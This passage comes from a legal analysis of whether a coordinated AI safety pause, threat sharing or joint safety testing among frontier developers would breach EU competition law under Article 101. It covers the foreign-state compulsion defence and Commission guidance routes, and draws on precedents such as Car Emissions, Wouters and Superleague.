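*Ladbroke* and *CIF* concerned the laws of EU member states, which have a duty not to undermine EU competition law. If Italy orders a cartel, the Italian competition authority must refuse to apply the order, and the companies can no longer use it as a defence for future conduct. The Commission cannot set aside an American order in the same way. If EU courts applied the defence to foreign orders without limit, another government could indefinitely protect a cartel that harms European customers.

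In the air cargo litigation, SAS Cargo argued that several Asian governments had made the airlines coordinate. The General Court accepted this argument for routes from Thailand, where the Thai Department of Aviation had set the surcharge rate, but only for part of the cartel's duration (Competition Intelligence, 2022). It rejected the argument for routes from places such as Hong Kong, Japan, India and Singapore.

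SAS then asked for a looser standard for governments outside the EU, under which the defence would succeed if a government had regulated or encouraged the conduct. The Court of Justice refused in *SAS Cargo Group A/S and Others v European Commission* (2026). According to Macfarlanes' summary of the ruling, the defence fails if the foreign law left the companies a way to avoid harming competition.

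A non-EU government's order can sometimes work as a defence, but the order must be at least as strict as a member state's. It is unclear whether the defence covers an order aimed at sales inside Europe. Thailand was regulating cargo that left its own airports, whereas a US order to pause would restrict what a customer in Munich could buy. The EU's highest court does not appear to have excused a company for obeying an order like that.

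### The same distinction in American courts

American judges have treated foreign companies in much the same way. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), 19 US states and many private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurance companies, of conspiring with American insurers to limit the liability cover available in the United States. The reinsurers replied that Britain regulated their market and that they had complied with its rules. The British government supported them.

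The Supreme Court ruled against the reinsurers by five votes to four. It held that the Sherman Act covered foreign conduct that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States. The majority saw no conflict between the two countries' laws, because British law did not require the reinsurers to act as they had, and they could have complied with both. The KEA members had been in the same position five years earlier, with the countries reversed. The US government would struggle to object if the Commission applied this rule to holders of an American certificate.

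In 2005 American buyers began suing Chinese manufacturers for fixing the price and quantity of their vitamin C exports. China's Ministry of Commerce told the trial court that it had required the manufacturers to fix both. The buyers pointed out that China had told the World Trade Organization in 2002 that it no longer controlled vitamin C exports. The trial court refused to dismiss the case, and in 2013 it entered a judgment of about $147 million against the manufacturers.

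An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2016, holding that it had to accept the ministry's reading of Chinese law. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018). It held that American judges should give a foreign government's statement about its own law "respectful consideration" but are not bound by it. They should consider how clear and well supported the statement is, and whether it is consistent with the government's earlier statements. The appeals court then examined Chinese law for itself and in 2021 ruled for the manufacturers again, by two votes to one. It found that Chinese law had required them to fix prices and quantities, and that comity justified dismissing the case.

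Compulsion succeeded where permission had failed in *Hartford Fire*, but it took 16 years. A clear, published order with penalties for breaking it would have avoided much of the argument. If the US government wrote a letter after the Commission had opened an investigation, the letter would raise the same doubts that American plaintiffs raised about the Chinese ministry.

### Replacing the certificate with an order

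The US government could use this distinction by ordering developers to pause instead of issuing a certificate. Amodei's November proposal for statutory speed limits is similar, although he did not present it as a way to deal with foreign competition law.

Article 101 prohibits agreements and other coordination between companies, so developers that each obeyed a delay ordered by US statute, without discussing it with each other, might not breach Article 101 at all. They would then need the compulsion defence only for contacts with each other that the order required. An order would also create the conflict between US and EU law that was missing in *Wood Pulp*, because a developer could no longer comply with US law by competing normally.

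To get these benefits, the order would have to take most of the important decisions away from the companies.

| Decision | Order that leaves a choice | Order that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who pauses | Developers may opt in | Every developer under US jurisdiction above a stated size must comply |
| Which models | Companies decide which of their models are dangerous | The statute or agency sets the threshold |
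| Where | The order doesn't mention foreign customers | The order expressly bans release to customers abroad as well |
| Which tests end the pause | An industry committee sets the pass mark | The agency sets it and judges the results |
| How long | Companies resume when they agree that it is safe | The pause has a fixed end date, or the agency ends it |
| Exceptions | Companies settle them among themselves | The agency decides each one on published criteria |

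If a US order banned releases only in the United States, a joint decision to delay in Europe too would be the companies' own choice. The US government could use export controls to block foreign sales, as it did with two of Anthropic's models, but European officials would doubt that a ban on foreign sales alone was about safety.

Letting a committee of company experts set the tests is the most tempting mistake, because officials will need the developers' technical help. In *CIF*, a similar committee counted heavily against the manufacturers. The companies can give the agency evidence, preferably separately, but the agency has to be able to overrule them and should sometimes do so.

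A pause that left AI developers no discretion could soon be aimed at the wrong models, because developers learn new things about their models every month. The agency itself would have to rewrite the order whenever the science changed, and it might not have enough staff who understood the science. A safety engineer would therefore prefer a flexible arrangement, even though that is the kind a competition lawyer would worry about most.

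Even a strict order might fail as a defence if the developers had agreed on the pause first and then asked the government to impose it. In *BNIC v Clair* (1985), the French cognac trade had negotiated a minimum price, which a minister then made binding. The Court of Justice held that the minister's order did not take the trade's agreement outside the competition rules. If European judges accepted the *Buist* plaintiffs' claim that the four AI companies already have an agreement, they could treat a later order as government approval of that private agreement.

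The order would also protect only conduct it required. Developers would still have to compete on the price and quality of the models they were allowed to sell. They could not use compliance calls to discuss what they would launch after the pause. If a US court suspended the order, any company that kept to the joint timetable would be doing so by choice, and the order would not protect it.

The US government also has no obvious power to tell a foreign developer such as Mistral what to sell in France. If Mistral joined the pause voluntarily, it could not claim it had been compelled, and its American partners would have trouble explaining why they had coordinated with a company the order did not cover.

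If the Commission rejected the defence and told the American companies to end their joint delay, the companies could face US penalties for releasing their models and European fines for continuing to withhold them. The pulp producers claimed that international law requires governments to show restraint in that situation. The Court of Justice declined to say whether they were right, and so did the Court of First Instance in *Gencor* 11 years later.

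## Judging an AI safety agreement under EU Article 101

Once the European Commission has established that EU law covers a pause agreed in California, it must decide whether the pause breaks Article 101. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Article 101(3) exempts a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. The companies have to prove that theirs meets them, and the agreement is void if they can't.

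In *AI & Antitrust*, an early study of how these rules apply to AI, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined 14 ways for AI developers to cooperate on safety. Some were routine, such as exchanging information and setting standards. The most drastic was the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI, and to help it instead. Hua and Belfield accepted that keeping such a promise could mean effectively shutting down a business, but concluded that none of the 14 should cause serious competition problems if the companies structured their cooperation carefully.

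Hua and Belfield's article appeared in spring 2021. That July the Commission fined carmakers for jointly holding back a technology. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed the main defence for agreements made in the public interest, while new Commission guidelines made some agreements with social benefits easier to defend. Threat sharing and safety standards are probably easier to defend than they were when the article appeared, but a coordinated pause is harder to defend.

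### What counts as an agreement

Article 101 covers "concerted practices" as well as signed contracts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) define a concerted practice as one in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, without having reached an agreement. The Commission must link the companies' contact to their later conduct on the market, but it can presume that a company that stays in the market takes account of what its rivals told it, unless the company proves otherwise.

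The *Buist* plaintiffs have to find a commitment in Amodei's essay and the replies to it, but the Commission could prove an infringement with less. Under its guidelines, a company that publicly urges its rivals to cut sales or capacity may do much the same harm as one that does so privately, unless customers benefit from the information. Amodei could reply that customers do benefit from knowing that a developer thinks its own products may become dangerous. The Commission would probably be more interested in the weeks of private work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the companies exchanged commercially sensitive information while preparing an anticompetitive agreement, the exchange alone would prove a concerted practice.

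### Restrictions by object

A restriction by object is an agreement harmful enough by nature that the Commission does not have to prove any actual effect on the market. Price fixing is the standard example. For other agreements, the Commission has to compare the market with what would probably have happened without the agreement, which is much harder.

Article 101(1)(b) lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A coordinated pause could limit all four. But the Court of Justice interprets the "by object" category strictly, and considers an agreement's content, aims, and economic and legal context before placing it in that category. The Commission usually relies on experience with similar agreements, but it can also classify a new kind of agreement by analysing its particular features. An AI pause could therefore be classified as a restriction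 by object even if no such pause had been prohibited before.

Good intentions would give the developers only limited help. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Irish beef processors with too many slaughterhouses planned to cut capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed in the industry paying the others to leave. The Court of Justice held that this was a restriction by object, even if the processors had only wanted to rescue an industry in crisis. Developers who agreed to stop training for six months would also be agreeing to cut output for a good reason.

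### The carmakers who held back a technology

The closest precedent is the Commission's *Car Emissions* decision of July 2021. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged their estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Each could then be fairly sure that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required.

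The Commission treated the carmakers' agreement to limit emission cleaning technology as a restriction by object, although nobody had fixed a price. It imposed fines of €875,189,000 (EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*). Volkswagen was fined close to €500 million and BMW close to €375 million (DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021)). Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before based a cartel case on limits to technical development (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Car emissions case*). AI developers could not expect the same discount, because the carmakers' case has already set that precedent.

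The carmakers' claim that they had not carried out the agreement did not help them, because a restriction by object can break Article 101 without being carried out (*Uncharted legal territory*, Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2021). AI developers who signed a conditional pause could therefore break Article 101 even if the conditions never arose.

The developers would reply that they would be agreeing to make their products safer, whereas the carmakers agreed to make theirs dirtier than they could have been. This is a real difference. The carmakers limited how clean their cars would be, a quality that benefits everyone. A rule that every model must pass certain safety tests sets a minimum and leaves each developer free to do better. But a pause would limit capability, which is much of what customers pay for, and could stop a developer from selling a model that was both better and safe. The *Car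 Emissions* decision is therefore a serious problem for a pause and a much smaller one for a safety standard. The carmakers settled, though, so the Commission did not have to defend its reasoning in a contested case.

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department sent the carmakers a letter listing eight kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021). Six of them have close equivalents in AI.

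| What the carmakers did | Why the department accepted it | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Built dosing software together | Each company configured it for its own cars | Shared testing software that each developer adapts to its own models |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand higher quality | A minimum set of safety tests |
| Focused joint development on one type of cleaning system | Each could develop and sell other types | Joint research into one safety method |
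| Standardised the AdBlue filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump | A common format for incident reports |
| Discussed a refill network | They shared demand data only in anonymous, aggregated form | Pooled statistics on attacks |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They were trying to influence legislation, not coordinate sales | Joint lobbying for an exemption |

The letter gives the department's views and is not a formal Commission decision, but AI developers can learn a lot from it because the companies in these examples mostly kept the freedom to do something better or different. The Commission also dropped its case about particle filters for petrol cars, but that is less useful as a precedent because it did so only for lack of evidence, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021).

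In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association, ACEA, a total of €458 million over the recycling of old cars (Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025)). The cartel lasted from 2002 to 2017. Among other things, the carmakers had agreed not to compete in advertising how recyclable their cars were. The UK's CMA added more than £77 million in fines on the same day, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

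AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing not to advertise their safety test scores for fear that marketing departments would exaggerate them. Customers would then find it harder to choose the safer model, and developers would have less reason to build one. ACEA was fined for organising the carmakers' meetings and contacts, which is also a warning to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

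### When a public-interest aim helps

In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice considered a Dutch Bar rule that banned lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the court held that it fell outside the prohibition because the Bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2006 the court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport. To use this exception, the companies must have a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary to achieve that aim and go no further than it requires.

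The Court of Justice of the European Union made the exception much narrower in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023). Before that judgment, an AI pause would have looked like a good candidate, because preventing a catastrophe is clearly a legitimate aim and developers say they cannot stop unless their competitors do too.

That case began when a group of leading football clubs tried to set up their own European league. FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, had rules that required their approval for new competitions, and they threatened to punish clubs and players who took part without it. The court held that such rules are restrictions by object unless clear, objective and non-discriminatory criteria govern the approvals. It also held that the *Wouters* exception cannot justify a restriction by object. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates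 the Scope of the Wouters Exception* describes this as an effort to "clarify and confine" an enigmatic exception. In January 2024 the court applied the same limit to minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers, so the limit also applies outside sport.

If a coordinated pause is a restriction by object, the companies cannot rely on *Wouters*, however dangerous the models are. They would have to meet all four conditions of Article 101(3).

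The companies could still argue that the pause's safety aim keeps it from being a restriction by object. The European Commission's guidelines accept this kind of argument for "sustainability agreements". If the companies show that their main aim is sustainability, and this creates reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission will examine its effects. The definition of sustainability is broad enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, and its central idea is that people today should not use resources in ways that compromise future generations' ability to meet their needs. Human extinction would eliminate that ability, although the Commission was plainly thinking about pollution and not about AI.

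The Commission refuses this treatment to agreements that "disguise" a limit on output or innovation. Developers could argue that a pause they announced openly does not disguise anything. The Commission would probably answer that the beef processors were also open about their plan. The Commission is more likely than not to treat a general pause as a restriction by object.

The *Wouters* exception can still apply to agreements that restrict competition only in their effects, which might include an agreement on common release tests. But the Dutch Bar in that case was regulating a profession under powers that Dutch law had given it. Four companies that write rules for themselves have much less authority, and it is unclear whether the Court of Justice would extend the exception to them.

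### Does avoiding a catastrophe count under Article 101(3)?

Even a restriction by object can qualify for exemption under Article 101(3), though this is hard in practice. One example in the Commission's guidelines is encouraging for AI developers. Washing machine producers covering almost the whole market agree to stop selling their least efficient models, which make up about 35% of sales. Customers who would have bought one of those models pay at least €40 to €70 more. But the average buyer recovers the extra cost within one to two years through lower bills, and the public benefits from less pollution. The Commission thinks this agreement would probably qualify.

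The first condition is that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. The Commission reads this broadly enough to include cleaner technology and more resilient infrastructure, so a lower risk of catastrophe could count. But the developers must explain exactly how the agreement produces the benefit and estimate how large it is. A general claim that AI might kill everyone would not be enough. They would have a stronger case if they showed that a particular model can break into company servers, as an OpenAI model did in July, and that six months would give the servers' owners time to fix the weaknesses.

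Both the agreement as a whole and each of its terms must also be indispensable. The Commission accepts that a company may need its rivals' cooperation when it would lose out by moving first, which is the developers' main argument. The developers would still have to explain why testing or a limited release to trusted customers would not work. They would also have to justify a fixed six-month period if some models could pass the safety tests in two months.

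Consumers must also receive a fair share of the benefit. "Consumers" here means the direct and indirect customers for the products the agreement covers, and the agreement must leave them no worse off overall. The Commission recognises three kinds of benefit. The first is a better or cheaper product. The second is the value customers place on the good their purchase does for others, which companies can measure by asking what customers would pay for it. The third is a "collective benefit" to a wider part of society, which counts if the customers substantially overlap with the people who benefit.

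Under the guidelines, cleaner air counts as a benefit to drivers who buy cleaner fuel, because they breathe it too. The water saved by growing sustainable cotton does not count as a collective benefit, because people who buy the clothes usually live far from the areas where it is saved. AI developers' European customers are like the drivers, because a catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else. But only the customers' own share of the benefit counts. Benefits to people who never use AI are excluded, and so are benefits to future generations, except to the extent that today's customers would pay for them. The test therefore leaves out much of the philosophical case for preventing extinction.

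Even so, the customers' share could be large enough. Suppose a six-month pause costs each subscriber €60 in lost benefits, and a regulator values preventing one death at €3 million. The pause would be worthwhile for subscribers if it reduced each one's risk of death by one in 50,000. Many AI researchers think the risk from advanced AI is far higher, but nobody can verify that a particular pause would reduce it by even that much.

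The Commission will accept non-quantitative evidence if it shows a clearly identifiable and more than marginal benefit to customers. It gives particular weight to reports from public authorities and recognised academic organisations. A government AI institute's report of a specific danger in a specific model would therefore help the companies much more than their own forecasts.

The last condition is that the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. An agreement can cover a whole industry if its members still compete vigorously on at least one important feature, such as price. A temporary limit is also acceptable if it has no effect on competition after it ends. The developers could point out that they would still compete to sell their existing models. Whether competition would recover fully after a pause is harder to predict, because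 a company that was about to overtake its rivals might have lost its chance.

The safety benefit is also in tension with this last condition. If only two of ten developers stop, customers can switch to the other eight and the risk barely falls. As more developers join, the safety benefit becomes more credible, but less competition remains.

A general six-month pause on new models would probably fail under Article 101, mainly because the companies could not prove the benefit or justify stopping safe models. A narrower pause would have a better chance if a public body had identified a specific danger, the pause covered only models that presented it, and each developer could resume as soon as it had fixed the problem. Even then, the companies would rely on an argument that the Commission has not yet accepted for AI.

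### Sharing threats

Threat sharing is the easiest kind of AI safety agreement to defend. The European Commission says non-confidential technical issues relevant to a whole industry, including health and safety matters, are generally not commercially sensitive. A report that attackers have found a way around models' safeguards should usually fit that description. Information about capacity, costs, customers or plans to enter a market may be sensitive. Developers who compare suspicious accounts to detect distillation would exchange some customer information, so they should share only what identifies the attacker.

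The Commission suggests that companies use an independent "trustee", who collects confidential data from each of them and returns only a combined version. This would work well for statistics on how often attacks happen, but badly during an attack, when a developer needs to know exactly which accounts to block.

Keeping the group too small is a less obvious risk. If the largest developers share strategically important information and shut out a smaller competitor such as Mistral, they may put it at a serious disadvantage. The Commission's remedy is to make the conditions for joining fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory. The group could still require members to have good security, and could refuse a company if it had evidence that the company was stealing from the others. With those safeguards, threat sharing would probably not breach Article 101(1) at all.

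### Joint testing and the research exemption

The EU's "block exemption" for research and development automatically excuses agreements that meet its conditions. Its definition of research includes "technical testing of products or processes". However, the research must lead to a product or technology, so the exemption is a better fit for developers who build a new set of safety tests together than for those who only test each other's finished models.

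Competitors can use the exemption only if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign. That share is measured in the market for whatever their research would improve or replace. The leading AI developers would almost certainly exceed the cap in a market for advanced models. If they were developing a safer way to train chatbots, the relevant market would probably be the one for chatbots. If they were developing a test for a danger that nobody can currently measure, there might be no existing product for it to replace, and then no cap would apply.

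All members must have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. This requirement could be a problem if the results included instructions for making a model more dangerous.

The companies also can't hide a pause inside a joint research project. The whole agreement generally loses the exemption if it limits output or sales, or if it bars the companies from doing independent research in the same field after the project ends. It can bar that research during the project, so developers might set up a long project and stop their own work in the meantime, but the Commission treats a research agreement as a restriction by object if its main purpose is to delay new products.

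Joint testing can be lawful without the block exemption. Basic research generally does not restrict competition, and some work on understanding how models reach their answers would count as basic research. Research agreements in which each company uses the results independently also rarely cause problems. For tests of unreleased models, the safest arrangement, which would probably be lawful, is for an independent laboratory or a government institute to run the tests and give the detailed results only to the company that owns the model.

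### Common release conditions

Common release tests resemble an industry standard. The guidelines treat standards favourably if any competitor can help write them and can use them on fair terms. For sustainability standards the Commission goes further and offers a "soft safe harbour", within which a standard is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably. It has six conditions:

1. The process is transparent and open to all interested competitors.
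2. Companies outside the agreement have no obligation to follow the standard.
3. Members can apply stricter standards if they wish.
4. Members exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires.
5. Companies that did not help write the standard can adopt it later.
6. The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or its members have no more than 20% of any affected market.

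If AI safety counts as sustainability, the leading developers could meet the first five conditions. Their market share is probably too large for the 20% limit, so they would have to show that the tests had little effect on price or quality. A standard can pass this way even if it covers most of a market. In one of the Commission's examples, 85% of clothing sold in the EU carries a fair-wage label, but the agreement is lawful because its effect on prices is too small to measure. Two-week safety tests would be easier to defend on this basis than three-month tests.

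The second condition is the hardest for anyone worried about catastrophe, because a single dangerous model from an outsider could cause one. Developers might want to pressure companies that refuse to test. Google and Microsoft, for example, also run large cloud businesses and could agree to stop hosting untested models. The Commission regards an agreement to directly pressure competitors not to sell non-compliant products as a restriction by object.

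A release condition is also easier to defend if it requires each model to pass a test than if it sets a common waiting period. A test lets each developer release its model when it is ready, whereas companies that agree to give governments 60 days instead of 30 are agreeing on delay itself. The Commission's definition of sustainability standards excludes agreements that limit output, so a waiting period could fall outside the safe harbour. A shared calendar of release dates would be even harder to defend.

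An open set of minimum tests would probably be lawful. The legality of a common waiting period is uncertain, and the companies would probably have to justify it under Article 101(3).

### Agreements that carry out a treaty

The Commission's guidelines offer another route, which might cover even a pause. An agreement between competitors falls outside Article 101, and so doesn't need to meet the four conditions, if it aims solely to ensure compliance with "sufficiently precise requirements or prohibitions" in a binding international treaty that a signatory state has not fully implemented or enforced. The Commission's examples of such rules include bans on child labour, on logging certain tropical trees and on using certain pollutants.

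No existing AI treaty seems to be precise enough. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU and the United States signed in 2024, sets general principles for governments. Under it, governments are meant to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but it doesn't impose one. A treaty that banned training runs above a stated amount of computing power until an inspector had approved them would be a much better fit. If the United States signed it but was slow to enforce it, developers could agree among themselves to obey the ban.

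The parties couldn't add a lower limit or a longer pause than the treaty requires, because the agreement would no longer aim solely at compliance. They might also have to persuade the Commission that an AI treaty belongs in this part of the guidelines, which is about sustainability. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, so a customer could still challenge the agreement.

This route would reverse the order of Amodei's plan, because governments would have to agree on the limits before the companies did. That would take much longer but give the companies a far stronger legal position.

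### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires each developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Developers might also argue from these duties that EU law already expects them to cooperate, but the duties apply to each company separately, and none requires competitors to agree on when to release their models.

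The Act also encourages developers to help draw up a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but signing is voluntary and the code does not provide for a joint pause. The Court of Justice held in *CIF* that official encouragement is not a defence. Where the law requires companies to share some information, the Commission expects them to share no more than the law requires.

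The European Commission says in its guidelines that companies are not liable if public authorities compelled their agreement "or where the public authorities reinforce the effect of the agreement". Read literally, the second condition would excuse a private pause that a government later endorsed. But the judgments cited in support are about when a member state breaks EU law by backing a cartel, and they do not establish that the cartel's members escape liability. A developer should not rely on this condition without asking the Commission what it means.

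The AI Act also makes it harder to show that a private pause is indispensable. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its release or withdraw it from the EU market. If four companies believed that their next models were too dangerous to sell, the Commission could ask why they had not given it the evidence and let it deal with each company separately. They could best answer that the Commission might act too slowly, or that the danger came from training the models rather than selling them in Europe.

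## Getting an answer from the European Commission

AI developers can ask the European Commission whether a planned safety agreement would break Article 101, but the Commission doesn't have to answer. Until 2004, companies could apply for a formal decision. Under a 1962 regulation, they notified their agreements to the Commission, which alone could grant an "individual exemption", a ruling that an agreement met the conditions now in Article 101(3). Oil companies obtained one in 1983 for a plan to share supplies in an emergency. By 1967 the Commission had a backlog of more than 37,000 cases, and it came to close most cases with a short informal letter. It also learned little from the notifications. In 1999 it counted only nine notified agreements in 35 years that it had prohibited without having received a complaint, presumably because companies did not notify their worst cartels.

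Regulation 1/2003, which took effect on 1 May 2004, abolished the system of notifying agreements to the European Commission. An agreement that meets the four conditions of Article 101(3) is now lawful without a prior decision, and companies must judge for themselves whether theirs does. According to the Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), they are "generally well placed" to do so because they are close to the facts. That is reasonable for a distribution contract, but developers planning a coordinated pause would have to assess a reduction in catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to measure.

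The companies could also be fined for an honest mistake about the law. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight companies had relied on a law firm's advice and on an Austrian court's ruling that their cartel was a minor one. The Court of Justice held that neither protected them from a fine.

### Does Europe have anybody to ask?

The European Commission has answered companies' questions about planned cooperation twice since July 2025. Individual exemptions ended in 2004, as Constantin (2026) correctly says in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, written on the day Amodei published his September essay. But the article's claim that "Europe has nobody to ask" for a waiver like the one Amodei wanted from Washington leaves out the Commission's answers.

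Germany has gone further since 2021 by entitling companies that want to cooperate with competitors to an answer from the Bundeskartellamt, its national competition authority, if they have a substantial legal and economic interest in one. The Bundeskartellamt is supposed to decide within six months, and its answer doesn't bind the Commission or other countries' authorities. It can only say that it sees no reason to act, because the Court of Justice held in *Tele2 Polska* (2011) that only the Commission can formally declare that an agreement complies with EU law.

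Constantin added that nobody had asked Brussels for clearance. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies may hold confidential talks with the Commission before they apply. Amodei's public request went only to Washington, and his essay did not mention Europe, as The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026) points out.

The Commission has four ways to give companies some certainty.

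| Route | Who starts it | How long it has taken | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal guidance letter | The companies | No deadline; the first two came almost three years after the 2022 notice | Nobody, though the Commission will not normally fine applicants who rely on it in good faith |
| Covid-19 comfort letter | The companies or their trade association | The first came within a month of the declaration of a pandemic | Nobody |
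| Article 10 decision | The Commission only | No known example | The Commission, national authorities and national courts |
| Binding commitments | The Commission opens a case and the companies make an offer | About one year and two years eight months in the two cases described below | The companies that made the offer |

### Informal guidance letters

An informal guidance letter is a published, non-binding Commission letter on how Article 101 applies to a novel agreement. The Commission created the tool in 2004, but set such strict conditions that it never formally issued a letter under them, according to Mayer Brown (2022). It relaxed the conditions in October 2022, but issued no letters for almost three more years. De Brauw (2025) suggests that companies had not submitted any sustainability plans for review, so the gap is weak evidence of how fast the Commission works.

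The Commission issued its first two comfort letters on 9 July 2025. One allowed BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and others to negotiate together for licences to patented technology (Hirst and Crofts, *Auto-sector licensing, port operators get EU guidance in first 'comfort letters'*, 2025). APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group, requested the other because it wanted to join other operators in buying electric container-handling equipment and setting technical standards for it. The Commission published the text of that letter in September (MLex, *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan*, 2025). Developers who wanted to agree on common safety tests could point to the port operators' standards. Neither letter would help with a coordinated pause, because neither group of companies planned to withhold anything from its customers.

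A request must raise a question that existing law and guidance do not answer. A request about a pause would easily meet this test, but one about threat sharing might not, since the Commission's guidelines already cover most of the problem. Answering the question must also serve the public interest, which depends on factors such as the economic importance of the product, the size of the investment and the Commission's own priorities.

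The Commission will not consider hypothetical questions, so companies can get an answer only once their planning has reached "a sufficiently advanced stage". But by the time rivals have worked out the details of a pause, they may already have exchanged information they should not have shared. They could reduce this risk by having outside lawyers draft the terms and by talking to the Commission informally before settling anything.

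The Commission will also normally refuse a request if the agreement is already before a court or competition authority in a member state. *Buist v. Anthropic* would not count because it is in California. A subscriber's lawsuit over the agreement in Munich could prevent all four developers from getting an answer.

Applying carries some risk for the companies. The application must include their own legal analysis and full information about the agreement. The Commission can share this material with national authorities, and can use it to open a case even if the companies withdraw their request.

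Applicants get a modest benefit in return. The Commission says it will "in principle" not fine applicants who rely on a letter in good faith. For a developer whose main fear is a Commission fine, Ünekbas (2022) therefore seems too harsh in doubting, in *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table*, that the new regime adds anything. But the assurance lapses if the facts change materially, and a letter about one generation of AI models might be out of date within months. National courts may take a letter into account or ignore it.

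### Comfort letters in an emergency

In April 2020, hospitals were running short of medicines for Covid-19 patients. The Commission gave a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, a trade association of generic drug makers, so that its members could coordinate production. It issued another in March 2021 for an event that matched vaccine developers with manufacturers.

The Commission withdrew its special Covid-19 framework on 3 October 2022, the day it adopted the revised notice on guidance letters (IEU Monitoring, 2022). It said the new letters would also be available in a crisis or other emergency (PubAffairs Bruxelles). Developers who discovered a dangerous capability would therefore apply under that notice and ask for a quick reply.

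The pandemic letters show that the Commission can act within weeks when it wants to, but they are weaker evidence that it would approve a pause. The drug makers were cooperating to supply more medicine, which customers wanted, whereas the AI developers would be cooperating to supply less of their own product.

### An Article 10 decision

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions. This is the closest thing left to an individual exemption. National authorities and courts may not issue rulings that contradict a Commission decision, so the decision should stop a damages claim in Munich as well as a Commission fine. A judge who thought the decision was wrong would have to ask the Court of Justice to rule on its validity.

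Companies have no right to apply. The Commission acts on its own initiative, in the public interest and only in exceptional cases. It had apparently never used the power by October 2022, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022). The Commission would first have to publish a summary and give outsiders at least a month to comment, which would be too slow for a halt that had to begin within days.

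The Commission would also have to conclude that the agreement really was lawful, which it probably could not do for a general six-month pause.

### Binding commitments

Under Article 9, companies under investigation can offer to change their conduct, and the Commission can make their promises binding without deciding whether they broke the law. In December 2011, the Commission opened a case against Apple and several publishers over e-book pricing, and a year later it accepted commitments from Apple and four of the publishers.

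A case about container shipping is closer to the AI debate. In November 2013 the Commission opened proceedings against shipping lines that had regularly announced planned price increases in public, because it feared that they were signalling their intentions to each other. In July 2016 it accepted promises from 14 lines to limit what they announced. The Commission might one day offer similar terms to AI executives who answer each other's essays about slowing down.

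Commitments can end an investigation, but they are a poor way to get permission for something new. A company that breaks them can be fined up to 10% of its turnover even if nobody proves that it infringed competition law. Commitments also do not prevent private claims. In *Gasorba* (2017), the Court of Justice held that national courts could still examine an agreement after the Commission had accepted commitments about it, and could treat the Commission's preliminary concerns as evidence.

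### What the Commission has said about pacing

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has publicly supported a slowdown. On 16 September 2026 she told the European Parliament that she would invite the main AI labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She gave no date and named no companies, according to The Next Web's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026). She also promised to work more closely with Canada and the UK on safety (Bertuzzi, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

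Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, took a different position the next day. In a speech in New York, published by the European Commission, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence" in keeping markets open. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports her view that competition reduces the risks of AI. Yet by November, officials in Brussels were warning that fierce competition was leading developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

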